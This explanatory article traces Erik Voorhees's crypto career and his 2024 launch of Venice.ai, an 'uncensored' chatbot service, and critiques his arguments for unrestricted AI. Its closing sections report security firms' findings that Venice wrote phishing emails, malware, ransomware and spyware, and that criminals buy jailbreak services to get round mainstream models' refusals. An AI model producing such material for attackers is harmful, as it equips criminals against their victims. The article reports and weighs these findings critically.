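# The founding and launch of Venice.ai by Erik Voorhees in 2024

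## Erik Voorhees before Venice: bitcoin, ShapeShift and the regulators

The American cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees opened Venice.ai, a chat and image-generation service, to the public on 10 May 2024. He offered it as a private, "uncensored" alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

A chat service like Venice runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes a reply to whatever a user types. The user's text is the prompt. The operator can put standing instructions ahead of it, known as the system prompt, to set the model's tone or tell it which subjects to refuse, for example. Some developers keep their models on their own servers. Others publish the parameters, the numbers set by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model. Such a model is open, though Venice and the press say "open-source". Training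 a published model further to change its behavior produces a fine-tuned version, and this can weaken the refusals that the original developer trained in. Venice uses "uncensored" to mean that it adds no content restrictions to those already in a model. "Permissionless", a term from cryptocurrency, describes a system that people can use without getting anyone's approval or proving who they are. Voorhees had spent most of thirteen years promoting permissionless money before he turned to AI.

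### Bitcoin, BitInstant and Satoshi Dice

Voorhees came to bitcoin through politics. In *Interview with Erik Voorhees*, he told Max Raskin that he was living in Dubai during the 2008 financial crisis and began reading about central banks. He concluded that a market economy with state-controlled money is a contradiction. Later he moved to New Hampshire for the Free State Project, which aimed to bring 20,000 libertarians to one small area where they would have outsized political influence. He clicked on an article about bitcoin there in May 2011, when the price was around $5, after a friend in the project posted it on Facebook. He thought the idea was stupid after one article but was in love with it after three. Voorhees is not an engineer ("I can't program anything", he told Raskin), and he felt like an idiot when he read bitcoin's founding paper. Bitcoin appealed to him because anyone could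 send money anywhere and no one could stop it.

Voorhees joined BitInstant, a New York start-up, as its third employee and worked on marketing. Buying bitcoin then often meant wiring dollars to Mt. Gox, an exchange in Japan, and waiting about two weeks. BitInstant kept its own money at Mt. Gox, so a customer could hand over cash at a 7-Eleven and have the same amount credited at the exchange within about an hour. Banks kept closing the company's accounts, and the staff kept opening new ones, expecting those to be closed too. Voorhees left after falling out with two investors, the Winklevoss twins. By his account, they wanted the company to be "overly compliant", while he and his colleagues wanted it to be "minimally compliant". BitInstant later suspended its service while its lawyers looked into the rules, and never resumed it.

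In April 2012, while still at BitInstant, Voorhees launched a gambling site called Satoshi Dice. The site published a list of bitcoin addresses, each with its own odds, and players bet by sending bitcoin to one of them. Winners got more bitcoin back, and losers got a tiny amount to signal that they had lost. Players didn't need an account and could check mathematically that the site had honoured its odds. At one point Satoshi Dice produced more transactions than everything else on the bitcoin network combined, according to a 2021 profile of Voorhees in CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site. He sold it in July 2013 for bitcoin worth about $11.5 million, having decided that he could not be both bitcoin's public advocate and the owner of its biggest casino.

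Before that sale he had sold shares in the site to the public, which led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to act against him. According to the SEC (2014), Satoshi Dice sold 13 million shares between August 2012 and February 2013 for 50,600 bitcoins, then worth about $722,659. A smaller venture, FeedZeBirds, which promised bitcoin to Twitter users for forwarding advertisements, had raised 2,600 bitcoins. Voorhees registered none of these offerings. In June 2014 he settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. He gave up $15,843.98 in profits, paid a $35,000 penalty, and agreed not to take part for five years in unregistered offerings of securities in exchange for virtual currency.

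Voorhees thought the case was unjust because the investors "had all made a bunch of money". They did make a profit in dollars when the site bought back the shares in July 2013 for about $3.8 million, but they got back only 45,500 of the 50,600 bitcoin they had put in, not counting any share of revenue paid out along the way. He argued more broadly to Raskin that an act without a victim is not a crime, and that the SEC does not need to exist as long as fraud is illegal.

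### ShapeShift and the separation of money and state

Voorhees had the idea for ShapeShift in early 2014, around the time Mt. Gox collapsed and lost about $400 million of its customers' money. An ordinary exchange holds its customers' coins, so it can lose them. Voorhees wanted to let people exchange one coin for another without that risk. He took the mechanism from Satoshi Dice, where a person sent in one transaction and got another back.

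Voorhees founded ShapeShift AG in Switzerland in July 2014, ran it from Colorado, and opened the site that August. *In the Matter of ShapeShift AG* (2024), the SEC order that ended a later case against the company, describes how a swap worked. A customer chose a pair of coins, such as bitcoin and ether, and the site quoted a rate. If the customer accepted and sent the first coin, ShapeShift sent the second from its own stock to the customer's wallet. The company was therefore the other party to every trade. It made its money from the spread, the gap between what it paid for coins and what it charged for them, and called itself a crypto "vending machine". At its peak it handled up to 20,000 trades a day in at least 79 coins. It never handled dollars or any other state currency.

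ShapeShift appealed to customers because they could trade without giving a name or opening an account. They left no coins with the company that hackers could steal, and it kept no list of names that thieves could steal or governments could demand.

Voorhees also had a political argument for this kind of business, and he laid it out at the Texas Bitcoin Conference in March 2015 under the slogan "separation of money and state". His remarks, which Bitcoin Magazine's *Erik Voorhees* quotes at length, rest on an analogy with the church. People once lived under authorities that told them what to worship, and how. Societies came to see this as wrong, because religion is too personal for the state to manage. Money shapes a person's life as much as religion does, and for many people more. A state monopoly on money is therefore wrong for the same reason, and the remedy is the same as well: let monies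 compete, as churches do. Advocates of gold and silver had spent decades trying to persuade politicians to allow this. Voorhees thought bitcoin would bring the change about whether they allowed it or not. (In 2024 he would extend the slogan to AI.)

The analogy is weakest where one person's use of money harms another. Voorhees says in the Raskin interview that courts should deal with fraud and that nothing more is needed. But a court has to know who the defendant is, and ShapeShift did not ask its customers to identify themselves.

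### The laundering report

On 28 September 2018 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation in which its reporters traced funds from more than 2,500 wallet addresses associated with reported crimes. They counted $88.6 million that had gone through 46 cryptocurrency exchanges over two years. About $9 million of this, roughly a tenth, passed through ShapeShift, according to CoinDesk's *WSJ Investigation Alleges $88 Million Laundered Through 46 Crypto Exchanges*. This was the largest sum for any exchange with a US presence. The "nearly $90 million" that some accounts attribute to ShapeShift is the total for all 46 exchanges. In one of the Journal's examples, someone used ShapeShift to convert $517,000 in ether into monero, a coin designed to hide its transactions, and the reporters could not trace the money further.

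Voorhees answered in a blog post three days later. He wrote that the $9 million, even if correct, was 0.15% of ShapeShift's volume, and that the company had helped with more than 30 investigations in 13 countries. According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Exchange ShapeShift Calls Money Laundering Claims 'Deceptive'* (2018), he also accused the reporters of misreading the blockchain. In his example, a suspect sent funds to another exchange, which paid ShapeShift ten months later in an unrelated transaction, and the Journal counted that payment as $70,000 of dirty money. He added that the Journal could do this kind of tracing only because ShapeShift published every swap online.

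The 0.15% is hard to reconcile with Voorhees's own numbers. It implies a volume of about $6 billion over the two years, but he put ShapeShift's volume in 2017 at $30.3 million a month, according to CoinDesk's *WSJ's ShapeShift Exposé Overstated Money Laundering by $6 Million, Analysis Says*. At that rate, the $9 million would be a little over 1% of the total. That is still a small share, but unless volume in the other months was many times higher, either the 0.15% or the $30.3 million is wrong.

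His complaint about the tracing got some support. The analytics firm CipherBlade redid the count in 2019 at ShapeShift's request, without pay by its own account, and found just under $3 million. Most of the gap arose because CipherBlade counted only the tainted coins and left out the rest of what was in the same wallets. Pawel Kuskowski, who ran another analytics firm, Coinfirm, thought the right figure was somewhere in between. He also doubted that anyone could determine it for the years before ShapeShift checked identities: "If you don't know the underlying clients, how do you know?"

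Findings by the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2025), contradict another part of the reply. ShapeShift's list of safeguards, reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *Erik Voorhees, CEO of ShapeShift, Defends Against Money Laundering Accusations*, said that it blocked "entire countries on the sanctions lists". OFAC found that between December 2016 and 9 October 2018, a period that includes the day of the blog post, ShapeShift carried out 17,183 swaps worth about $12.57 million with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. Nearly all the swaps were with users in Iran. The company had no sanctions programme in that period and adopted one only after a subpoena, although it held at least some IP addresses that indicated where its users were. It agreed to pay $750,000. OFAC classed the case as non-egregious and said the swaps were a small percentage of ShapeShift's business.

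ShapeShift had meanwhile given up anonymous trading. A few weeks before the Journal's article, it announced that customers would have to identify themselves, and the checks began in October 2018. Voorhees called this a "proactive" step, taken because the risk of not doing it had grown too great, but in the 2021 profile he said, "I'm not proud of spying on innocent people for the State." He told CoinDesk that ShapeShift lost 95% of its users as a result. The firms that ran the checks earned more per customer than ShapeShift did.

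### From company to DAO

In January 2021 ShapeShift announced that it would stop selling coins from its own stock. Its website would instead connect users to decentralised exchanges, blockchain programs that carry out trades with no company in the middle. Since ShapeShift was no longer a party to the trades, it dropped the identity checks.

Six months later, on 14 July 2021, ShapeShift announced that it would dissolve itself and hand control to a DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation, in which the holders of a crypto token make decisions by vote. The supply of the token, FOX, was set at about a billion (ShapeShift, 2021). ShapeShift's customers, along with users of other crypto services, could claim 34%, employees and shareholders got 32%, and 24% went into a treasury for the DAO to spend. Anyone with 100 FOX could put a proposal to the vote, and a vote counted if holders of 0.4% of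 the supply took part. Token holders would set budgets for teams such as products and marketing, and the team leaders would decide how to spend them. To guard against theft, a group of ShapeShift employees kept some control over the treasury at first.

CoinDesk's reporter asked Voorhees whether dissolving ShapeShift was just a stylish way of declaring bankruptcy, since he admitted the company had struggled for years. He replied that insiders' tokens were locked for three years, so insiders would lose out if the project failed. He said he was dissolving the company because a company is always tied to some jurisdiction and has to follow its rules. "I will bend rules, but I'm not going to break clear laws," he said. He put it more strongly to Raskin, saying that he cared more about helping people than about following laws. Dissolving the company looked like a way to keep to both statements,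 if the identity rules applied only to companies. Aaron Wright, a lawyer who had helped draft Wyoming's law on DAOs, told CoinDesk that nobody yet knew clearly how regulators would treat them. The DAO went ahead and relaunched the website in January 2022, again with no identity checks, as ShapeShift (2022) announced.

On 5 March 2024 the SEC (2024) charged ShapeShift AG with having operated its earlier business as an unregistered dealer, and the company settled for $275,000 without admitting or denying the findings. US law defines a dealer as anyone in the business of buying and selling securities for their own account. ShapeShift's vending-machine design had spared customers from leaving their coins with an exchange, but it meant that the company bought and sold coins for its own account. The SEC considered some of those coins securities, so in its view ShapeShift should have registered.

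Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented in a mocking statement titled *On Today’s Episode of As the Crypto World Turns*. They objected that the order did not identify which of the 79 coins were securities or explain why any of them were, and that it alleged no harm to anyone. They also wrote an imaginary dialogue in which the SEC tells a firm that it can't register if it doesn't know whether its coins are securities, or if some of them are not, and that it should hire a lawyer. They were plainly right about the coins, since the order gives the question one sentence and a citation to a 1946 Supreme Court case. The lack of harm matters less legally, because the duty to register does not depend on it. Voorhees himself stayed fairly quiet. A lawyer's commentary in Law360 (2024) called the penalty relatively minor and attributed the attention the case received to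 the dissent.

According to the SEC's order, ShapeShift stopped trading with customers in early 2021 and announced its dissolution that July. The crypto news site Decrypt has dated the announcement of its closure to March 2024, but that is the month of the settlement. By then ShapeShift AG had no revenue and no full-time employees, though it still existed and signed the settlement, and the website carried on under the DAO. Venice opened to the public about two months after the settlement.

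## The launch of May 2024: announcement, team and money

Voorhees told Decrypt that he went into AI because he thought large firms close to government were capturing it. He had made much the same complaint about central banks and money for a decade. In April 2025 he gave a more historical version to an interviewer, Chris (2025), in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*. He said that central powers have always tried to control the systems at the foundation of society, and he placed Venice in a tradition that began with the separation of church and state.

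His start date is less clear. Decrypt writes loosely of the three years after 2021, while later reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), give 2024 as the founding year. The press coverage gives no incorporation date for Venice.ai Inc., the company's legal name. Both versions could be right if Voorhees spent some years thinking about AI and set up the company in 2024. He would then have had a little over four months at most to get a working service ready, which is quick but plausible because Venice ran open models that other developers had already trained. CoinDesk wrote that Venice "seemed to ship instantly", but Voorhees announced it on the day it opened, so outsiders could not see the earlier work.

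Venice was named after the Italian city, which "was a place of markets, trade, culture and civilizational advancement", according to a passage from the company's website quoted in *Venice AI*, an undated article on the Philippine news site Inquirer.net. The service was supposed to speed up machine intelligence "regardless of the diktats of the authoritarians" and bring some beauty and humanity to it.

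### The announcement

On 10 May 2024 Voorhees announced Venice in a thread on X, giving its purpose as "unfettered civilizational advancement". He described it as similar to ChatGPT or Claude but "without all the Orwellian stuff", and said it would not censor conversations or "inject bias, safetyism, or political propaganda". He also said people could start using it in under five seconds, from anywhere in the world and without an account.

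Voorhees was promising that the company running the models would treat its users differently. None of the claims that CoinDesk picked out concerned how capable the models were. "Safetyism" is a dismissive word for excessive caution, and he presumably had in mind chatbots that refuse harmless requests. CoinDesk nevertheless introduced Venice as "a safer and more neutral alternative" to ChatGPT and Claude. That makes sense if "safer" refers to the user's privacy, but someone worried about what a chatbot might help people do would probably call Venice less safe.

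Voorhees posted an essay, "The Separation of Mind and State", alongside the thread. It extended his old slogan about money to AI. Axios quoted his complaint from the essay about the "weird, creepy, paternalistic censorship" in the leading AI apps in 2024, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, quoted it in 2025.

### Six employees and one investor

Venice had six employees on the day it opened, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024). Voorhees was chief executive and the only investor, and he said the company did not need external funding. The Block did not report how much of his own money he had put in. He had previously fallen out with two investors at BitInstant over how closely to follow the rules.

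He also told The Block that Venice was not a crypto app. It did use a blockchain to take payments that needed no one's approval, and it gave a free Pro account to anyone who held MOR, the token of Morpheus, a planned decentralised computing network.

The chief operating officer, Teana Baker-Taylor, came from the policy side of the crypto industry. From May 2022 to February 2024 she was vice president of policy and regulatory strategy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Circle, which issues a stablecoin, a token designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. She had also been UK director of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and UK general manager of another exchange, Crypto.com. According to CoinDesk's speaker biography, *Teana Baker-Taylor*, she was a non-executive director of CryptoUK, a trade body that works on what it considers balanced and proportionate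 regulation. The crypto news site DL News put her move rather than the product in its headline, *Former Circle policy VP joins Bitcoiner Erik Voorhees in new AI venture*.

Baker-Taylor told The Block that privacy is "a human right under threat" from governments and from companies that profit from people's data. She said that policymakers already oversee how people spend their money and should not oversee their thoughts too. She added that Venice did not want to spy on its users, sell their data or build a "honeypot", a store of data valuable enough to attract thieves. Her argument could persuade someone who accepts financial regulation. To accept Voorhees's argument, that person would also have to agree that the state should leave money alone.

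### Who counts as a founder

In May 2024 reporters named only Voorhees as founder. Unchained, a crypto podcast, listed him as "Founder and CEO" and Baker-Taylor as COO. CoinDesk gave them the same titles when it interviewed them at Consensus, its annual conference.

Voorhees and Baker-Taylor's titles began to vary between sources in October. In interviews that two crypto outlets published on the 14th, Delphi Digital called Voorhees the founder of Venice, while The Block's *It doesn’t matter if AI scares you, it’s inevitable* (2024), an episode of its podcast The Scoop, presented him and Baker-Taylor as co-founders. A month later Baker-Taylor spoke at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers. Her biography in Devcon's *The Future of AI* (2024) gives her title as COO and does not call her a founder. Speakers usually write or approve these biographies, so this one is probably more reliable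 than a podcast's introduction. GeekWire also called her COO early in 2025.

By 2026 SiliconANGLE was naming a different second founder, writing that Voorhees and Jesse Proudman had founded Venice in 2024. Proudman is a Seattle entrepreneur who sold the cloud-computing company Blue Box to IBM in 2015. He then started a crypto trading company, Strix Leviathan, which spun out Makara, an investing start-up that the investment firm Betterment bought in 2022. He and Voorhees had been classmates at the University of Puget Sound.

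GeekWire's two articles about Proudman give slightly different impressions. In early 2025 it reported that he had connected with Voorhees in 2024 and was now Venice's chief technology officer. He called the idea of keeping all of a user's data on the user's own devices "really compelling". In July 2026 GeekWire added that he had started building Venice on nights and weekends in 2024, while he was a vice president at Betterment, before leaving to work on it full-time. The 2026 article credits the founding to Voorhees in one paragraph and calls Proudman a co-founder in the next.

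GeekWire does not give the month when Proudman's nights and weekends of work began. If it was before 10 May, he helped to build the product that opened that day, and the title of co-founder fits. If he began in the autumn, he joined a service that was already running, though start-ups may also give the title to someone who arrived early and turned out to matter. *Self-Sovereign Intelligence* (2026), published by Archetype, one of Venice's investors, calls Voorhees a "co-founder" and praises him together with Proudman and someone named as Jon ShapeShift, but it does not identify the other founder or founders.

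On this evidence, Voorhees founded Venice. Baker-Taylor was an executive from the launch, and Proudman worked on the product from some point in 2024. GeekWire's 2026 article does not mention Baker-Taylor or include her in its photograph of the leadership team, though that does not establish whether she had left.

### A launch covered by the crypto press

Venice may not have been a crypto app, but most of the journalists who wrote about it covered crypto. Axios, a general news outlet, was the exception. It ran a short item on 14 May, but this followed up an earlier story about the blockchain industry's part in the fight over open and closed AI. Axios described Voorhees as "a cypherpunk from way back", referring to the activists who, from the 1990s, promoted encryption as a protection against state surveillance.

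Axios attributed one claim to Venice, writing that the app "says it doesn't store your questions". It stated as fact that Venice does not censor answers and that the computers producing them do not receive the user's identity. A reporter can test for censorship by asking the app contentious questions, but cannot see from outside what information those computers receive about the user, so Axios was relying on the company's word for that claim.

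Voorhees and Baker-Taylor spoke at greater length the same day in Unchained's *Erik Voorhees' New Venture* (2024). They complained of chatbots so politically correct that they refused to make images of white people, and warned that AI companies might censor their models to please the Chinese government and enter its market. The conversation then turned to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy but has a far smaller market share than Google. Most people have not switched despite having had years to do so, which suggests that privacy alone would not win Venice a mass audience. They also called the SEC's approach to crypto "a joke", ten weeks after ShapeShift AG had settled with the agency.

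Unchained introduced Venice as "powered by a decentralized crypto network", which was premature. Four days earlier, Voorhees had told The Block that Venice would use Morpheus "as it launches". Unchained's summary later says that the guests intended Venice to eventually use Morpheus or similar networks.

The October interviews covered a wider range of topics. The Scoop's outline shows about five minutes on moderation on Venice and about eleven on whether AI should have rights. Polkadot, another blockchain project, sponsored the episode. Delphi Digital opened its "Crypto x AI Month" with a 57-minute interview with Voorhees.

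At Devcon on 14 November, Baker-Taylor spoke about the danger of a few powerful companies controlling AI and becoming "the arbiter of truth". The abstract of her talk describes the alternative, open, uncensored and decentralised AI, as "impervious to political fancy and ideology". This goes too far, because whoever trains an open model chooses its training text and the requests it will refuse. Publishing the parameters lets other people try to undo those choices, but the model that most people download still contains them.

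In December CoinDesk (2024) named Voorhees one of the 50 people who had defined the year in crypto, listing him under Venice rather than ShapeShift. He was among the 40 it considered "only a little less influential" than the top ten, which included Donald Trump and Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock. That group of 40 also included Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, and Pump.fun, a site for launching memecoins. CoinDesk chose people for their "projects, ideas, leadership, personality, or notoriety", and avoided featuring the same names every year. The list is decent evidence that people in crypto had noticed Venice, but not much evidence of its importance in AI.

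Apart from the item in Axios, Venice's publicity in 2024 came almost entirely from crypto outlets and conferences. Their audiences already knew Voorhees, and many probably shared his politics. As a result, Venice received a friendly reception and little scrutiny from people who knew how AI services work.

### From self-funding to a $1 billion valuation

Some people outside crypto did find the service. Inquirer.net reported that searches for "Venice AI" in the Philippines had risen by 1,750% in a week. The figure came from Google Trends, which shows relative interest rather than the number of searches, so the rise may have started from almost nothing.

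GeekWire published more useful user numbers in early 2025, when Venice had more than 850,000 registered users and more than 50,000 daily users, or about 6% of the registered total. The daily figure is a better guide to how many people relied on Venice, since many people who register for a free service never come back. Venice also let people chat without registering, so well over 850,000 people may have tried it.

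Venice had about 20 employees by this time and still had no outside investors. It had just created its own crypto token, VVV, less than a year after Voorhees said that Venice was not a crypto app. Developers who "staked" the token (locked it up for a time) got a share of Venice's computing capacity without paying for each request.

The self-funding ended on 1 July 2026, when Venice announced that it had raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Dragonfly, a crypto-focused investment firm, led the round, and Coinbase Ventures was among the other investors. Venice said it had more than 3.5 million registered users and had become profitable in the first quarter of the year. SiliconANGLE and GeekWire both reported about 45 employees, up from roughly 15 a year earlier. GeekWire had counted about 20 in early 2025, so either the company shrank for a while or one of the counts was imprecise.

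Investors paid $65 million for 8.98% of the company and 1.5 million VVV tokens, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026). They also got warrants to buy another 5 million tokens over eight years for about $66.5 million. If the whole $65 million was for the 8.98% stake, the price implies a valuation of about $724 million, and less if part of the money was for the tokens. The Block does not explain why this is lower than the reported $1 billion. There may be a good reason, but on the published terms the $1 billion valuation looks generous.

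Voorhees said he had waited on purpose. By his account, most crypto projects sell tokens to venture capitalists on undisclosed terms and promise to build a product later, and he wanted to do the opposite. He also said neither the company nor its team had sold any VVV. If so, his own money and customers' payments presumably funded Venice for its first two years. The plan changed mainly in scale. Venice now wanted its own data centre to reduce the number of processors it rented, and Voorhees was aiming for "at least a few hundred million people and several billion AI agents".

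## The argument Voorhees published with the launch

Voorhees posted "The Separation of Mind and State" on his personal site, which takes its name from his older slogan about money. The podcaster Gabriel Custodiet, whose show is about privacy, linked to it from his own interview with Voorhees as the "explanation of project". The passages that Axios and GeekWire quoted, his April 2025 interview with Chris and his complaint about firms close to government together give an argument in five steps:

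1. No group of people should have a monopoly over an institution at the foundation of society.
2. Religion, language and money are institutions of this kind, and people have freed each of them from the state or are still trying to.
3. Machine intelligence is another such institution.
4. A few large companies close to government are coming to control it.
5. People therefore need private, unrestricted access to open models.

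Axios confirms that the comparison with the church was in the essay. The steps about language and money come from the interview, so Voorhees may have put them differently in 2024.

### From church to money to mind

Voorhees treats the separation of church and state as the model for the later efforts he describes. He told Chris that it began several centuries ago and that people now consider it essential to objective government as well as to religious liberty. In the 1990s, the cypherpunks tried to separate language from the state through encryption. The US government at the time classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so the cypherpunks wrote and distributed encryption software themselves. Bitcoin's early supporters took the same approach to money.

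This account simplifies the history. In the 1990s, the US government wanted to be able to read people's messages, which is a serious matter, but it did not have a monopoly over language. Encryption did spread and now protects most web traffic, but bitcoin has not come close to replacing the dollar.

The cypherpunks, bitcoin and Venice share a method more than a record of success. Their supporters build tools that work without permission instead of waiting for politicians to grant it. In *Can a Privacy-Based Ecosystem Unlock the Self-Governed Mind?*, a sympathetic article from the libertarian group The Advocates of Self-Government, Diamond-Michael Scott connects this method with agorism, the idea that people become free by building institutions outside the state's control rather than by voting. He calls Venice less a company than a declaration.

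Encryption does not transfer easily to a chat service. It hides a message from everyone who lacks the key, including whoever delivers the message, but the computer running a language model needs the prompt in readable form to produce an answer. Venice says on its website that each GPU provider, the owner of the graphics processors that run the model, can see the text of one conversation but not the user's identity or the rest of their history.

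Scott's best example is a journalist under an authoritarian regime, whose questions about corruption to an ordinary chatbot could become evidence. If Venice works as described, this journalist is safer there than with a service that keeps a log under their name. But they still have to trust the provider not to keep the text, and trust Venice, which by Voorhees's account knows its users' email and IP addresses, not to help anyone link the text to them. Running an open model on their own computer would avoid both risks and be closer to what the cypherpunks had in mind, but most people don't have the hardware for a good one. On a later podcast, Unchained's *The Chopping Block*, Voorhees explained why "provable privacy" is "a Sisyphean technical challenge", according to the podcast's summary.

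The journalist mainly needs privacy. A chatbot that kept no records but refused to write malware would serve them almost as well, so the example gives little support to the "unrestricted" part of Voorhees's conclusion.

As for machine intelligence being a foundation of society, that was a prediction in May 2024. It looks better now than it did then.

### Companies and the state

Voorhees aimed his sharpest complaints in the essay at companies. After the line about creepy, paternalistic censorship, he asked, "Are you interacting with AI, or with a multi-billion dollar bias simulator?" But OpenAI decides what ChatGPT will refuse, and a company's content rules are not state control. His comparison with religion counts against him, because separating church from state protects each church's freedom to set its own doctrine from government interference. By the same reasoning, the government should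 leave OpenAI's rules alone, and people who dislike them should use a competitor such as Venice. Voorhees would probably agree, but then Venice is just a company with different rules, and it hasn't separated anything from the state.

His premise about monopoly does cover companies, since he objects to control by "any specific group of people". He also links the state to this control by arguing that the large AI firms are close to government. In launch week, he and Baker-Taylor discussed with Unchained how governments could manipulate information for their own benefit. Their example of a company that censors its models to enter the Chinese market is a good one, because the company would be enforcing the state's rule. But they raised it only as a risk, and another of their examples, a chatbot that refuses to make images of white people, is hard to blame on any government.

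Voorhees also thinks that hidden restrictions are dangerous in their own way. The Advocates of Self-Government quote him as saying that a cage with iron bars is injurious, while one with invisible bars is "insidious". He has a point, because users can tell when a chatbot refuses but often can't tell when it leaves something out, and the companies' rules do reflect somebody's opinions. People who worry about dangerous AI have had a similar debate. In the discussion of *Public facing censorship is safety theater*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that the left is just as frustrated by restrictions on sex education and queer topics as the right may be by restrictions on "non-woke" discussion. Venice is milder on its website than its founder is, and grants that the major AI companies have "good intentions" in their content policies.

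It is also doubtful that anyone was close to a monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all competing in 2024. Voorhees described the industry to Chris as fast-moving and noisy, and said that teams like Mistral, a French developer, and Dolphin, which makes fine-tuned versions of published models, were producing increasingly competitive models "without massive resources". If small teams can do that, nobody has captured machine intelligence yet. He could fairly reply that a handful of firms under one government's influence would be bad enough, but that is a weaker claim than the one about monopoly. By July 2026 Venice was offering more than 200 models, including proprietary ones, according to SiliconANGLE. Selling access to closed models is in tension with an argument for open ones.

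Open models do not free anyone from the big companies either. Voorhees credited Meta for releasing Llama 3, its open model of April 2024, and told Chris that Venice's users benefit from the base models that companies like Meta publish. Meta could stop publishing these models, and they reflect the choices it made in training them. Venice also stress-tests models for censorship and rejects some. Baker-Taylor told GeekWire that people should have access to machine intelligence "that hasn't been adulterated". Her statement overlooks these choices by Meta and Venice, as did the abstract of her Devcon talk. She and Voorhees presumably knew about them, because Unchained's notes on their interview include a discussion of why it is hard to remove sexist and racist views from language models.

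The church analogy can also lead to a conclusion Voorhees would not want. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why We Need a Separation of AI Church and State* casts the AI labs themselves as the church. It argues that they sell salvation in the form of cured diseases and a rescued civilisation and also write the safety frameworks, while nobody independently proves their claims about their models. The post concludes that nothing inside such an institution would separate these powers, so pressure would have to come from outside. That could well mean a regulator.

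Voorhees's slogan applies best to a law against open models. In October 2024 he told Delphi Digital that one of the biggest dangers to humanity would be people becoming convinced that open-source AI is too dangerous, leading governments to outlaw or heavily restrict it. Such a law would let the state decide who may supply a language model, and what he says about churches would apply to it directly. The law might still be justified, depending on how much harm open models do.

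### Speech without a victim

Breaking up a monopoly would not be enough to give Voorhees unrestricted models, because ten competing companies could all publish open models that refuse to help build a bomb. To object to that, he needs a separate argument about harm, which the essay makes briefly in a passage quoted by GeekWire. He wrote that it is not Venice's business to regulate or censor the thoughts people develop in their own minds, and that "it follows" that the same is true of thoughts they develop with the help of a "machine mind".

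Voorhees's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a language model gives people information and finished work that they wouldn't have by thinking alone. Some of that work, such as a computer program, can be useful or dangerous to other people whatever the user was thinking.

Voorhees told Chris that no exchange of words with a machine can be unethical, however distasteful, because it has no victim. He had applied similar reasoning to crime in general with Raskin. Someone might later use what the machine wrote to do harm, but he thought this no more justified limiting speech with a machine than limiting speech with a pencil. Of people who are "concerned" about "safety" at the expense of free speech, he said, "we don't care to address them". He ended the interview by saying that tribes that feared fire froze in darkness, though societies that kept fire also have many rules about its use.

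He has also compared asking a model how to make a bomb with searching for the same thing on Google. This is a better comparison than the pencil because Google, unlike a pencil, gives people information they didn't have. Some of that information is dangerous, and few people want to shut Google down for it. But a model can also answer follow-up questions and fit its advice to the person asking. How much this adds depends on how capable the model is, so the comparison was easier to defend in May 2024 than it is at the end of 2026.

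Some exchanges with a machine have a victim from the start. Venice makes images as well as text, and a sexual image of a real person made without their consent arguably wrongs them even if the user never shows it to anyone. Child abuse material is the clearest case. Çelebi (2025) reported in *Why DIG AI is the most dangerous malicious AI of 2025* that the security firm Resecurity listed such material among the things criminals could make with DIG AI, a separate, uncensored assistant on the darknet. A bad answer can also harm a user in crisis, though Voorhees might say that adults are entitled to take that risk.

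Privacy creates a further difficulty, as it did with ShapeShift's anonymous customers. Chat logs can be good evidence of who committed a later crime, but Voorhees built Venice not to store them.

GeekWire reported in early 2025 that Venice had some safety mechanisms to prevent abuse and illegal activity. If no exchange with a machine can be unethical, these mechanisms had no clear purpose, except perhaps to keep the company out of legal trouble. Either the principle has exceptions or Venice did not fully follow it.

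### Do unrestricted models add to crime?

Voorhees argues that the person who acts is responsible for any later harm. This leaves open whether unrestricted models make harmful acts more common, a question on which security researchers have published a good deal since 2025.

Sophia Taylor's *Unleashed AI*, an article for the security company Certo, reported that Venice was gaining popularity on hacking forums. In Certo's tests, Venice produced phishing emails and malicious code that mainstream chatbots typically refuse to write. KnowBe4's *New Unrestricted AI Tool Can Assist in Cybercrime* (2025) repeats Certo's judgement that Venice provides malicious output and "appears designed to do so without hesitation". CPO Magazine's *Black Hat Hackers Have Their First “Brand Name” AI Chatbot in Venice.ai* reports that the findings extended to ransomware and to spyware tailored to particular devices.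 It adds that malicious hackers had until then mostly used chatbots to polish the English in their phishing emails.

Certo sells security software and KnowBe4 sells training against phishing, so both have something to gain from the alarm. Still, Venice may well have complied, since it advertises compliance. The remark about design goes too far, because a service can be designed not to refuse requests without being designed for crime. Tests like Certo's also show only what a model will write, not how many people have used Venice in a real attack or whether they would have managed without it.

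There is evidence that most criminals managed without services like Venice. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which covers the situation at the end of 2025, found that the criminal market had settled on jailbreak services, which get around the refusals of commercial models. Sellers kept announcing "uncensored" alternatives, but criminals kept exploiting the mainstream platforms. Users began getting around ChatGPT's refusals as soon as OpenAI released it in late 2022, according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*.

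This supports Voorhees's argument only up to a point. If criminals pay for jailbreaks, refusals must be slowing them down or costing them money. A service without refusals spares them both, and Venice charged $18 a month, or nothing for a version with fewer features. Trend Micro also concluded that the barrier to entry had collapsed, although it expected criminal AI to improve in 2026 rather than grow explosively.

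The hardest evidence for Voorhees to answer concerns what happens after someone discovers the abuse. In The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, a security researcher, Simonovich, described a growing number of uncensored models, including "entire ecosystems" built on open ones. Some malicious tools ran on Grok, which xAI hosts, and others on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. In theory xAI could identify the tools that use Grok and cut them off, though Simonovich expected a cat-and-mouse game. Mistral can't do the same with Mixtral, because criminals can run their own copies. Venice could also cut off a customer, but by Voorhees's account it doesn't know what its customers write, so it would struggle to tell which of them to cut off. Closing Venice would still leave the open models available to anyone able to run them.

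Resecurity's headline figure, as Çelebi reports it, is a 200% surge in malicious AI tools. More tools do not necessarily mean more successful crimes, so the figure shows less than it seems to.

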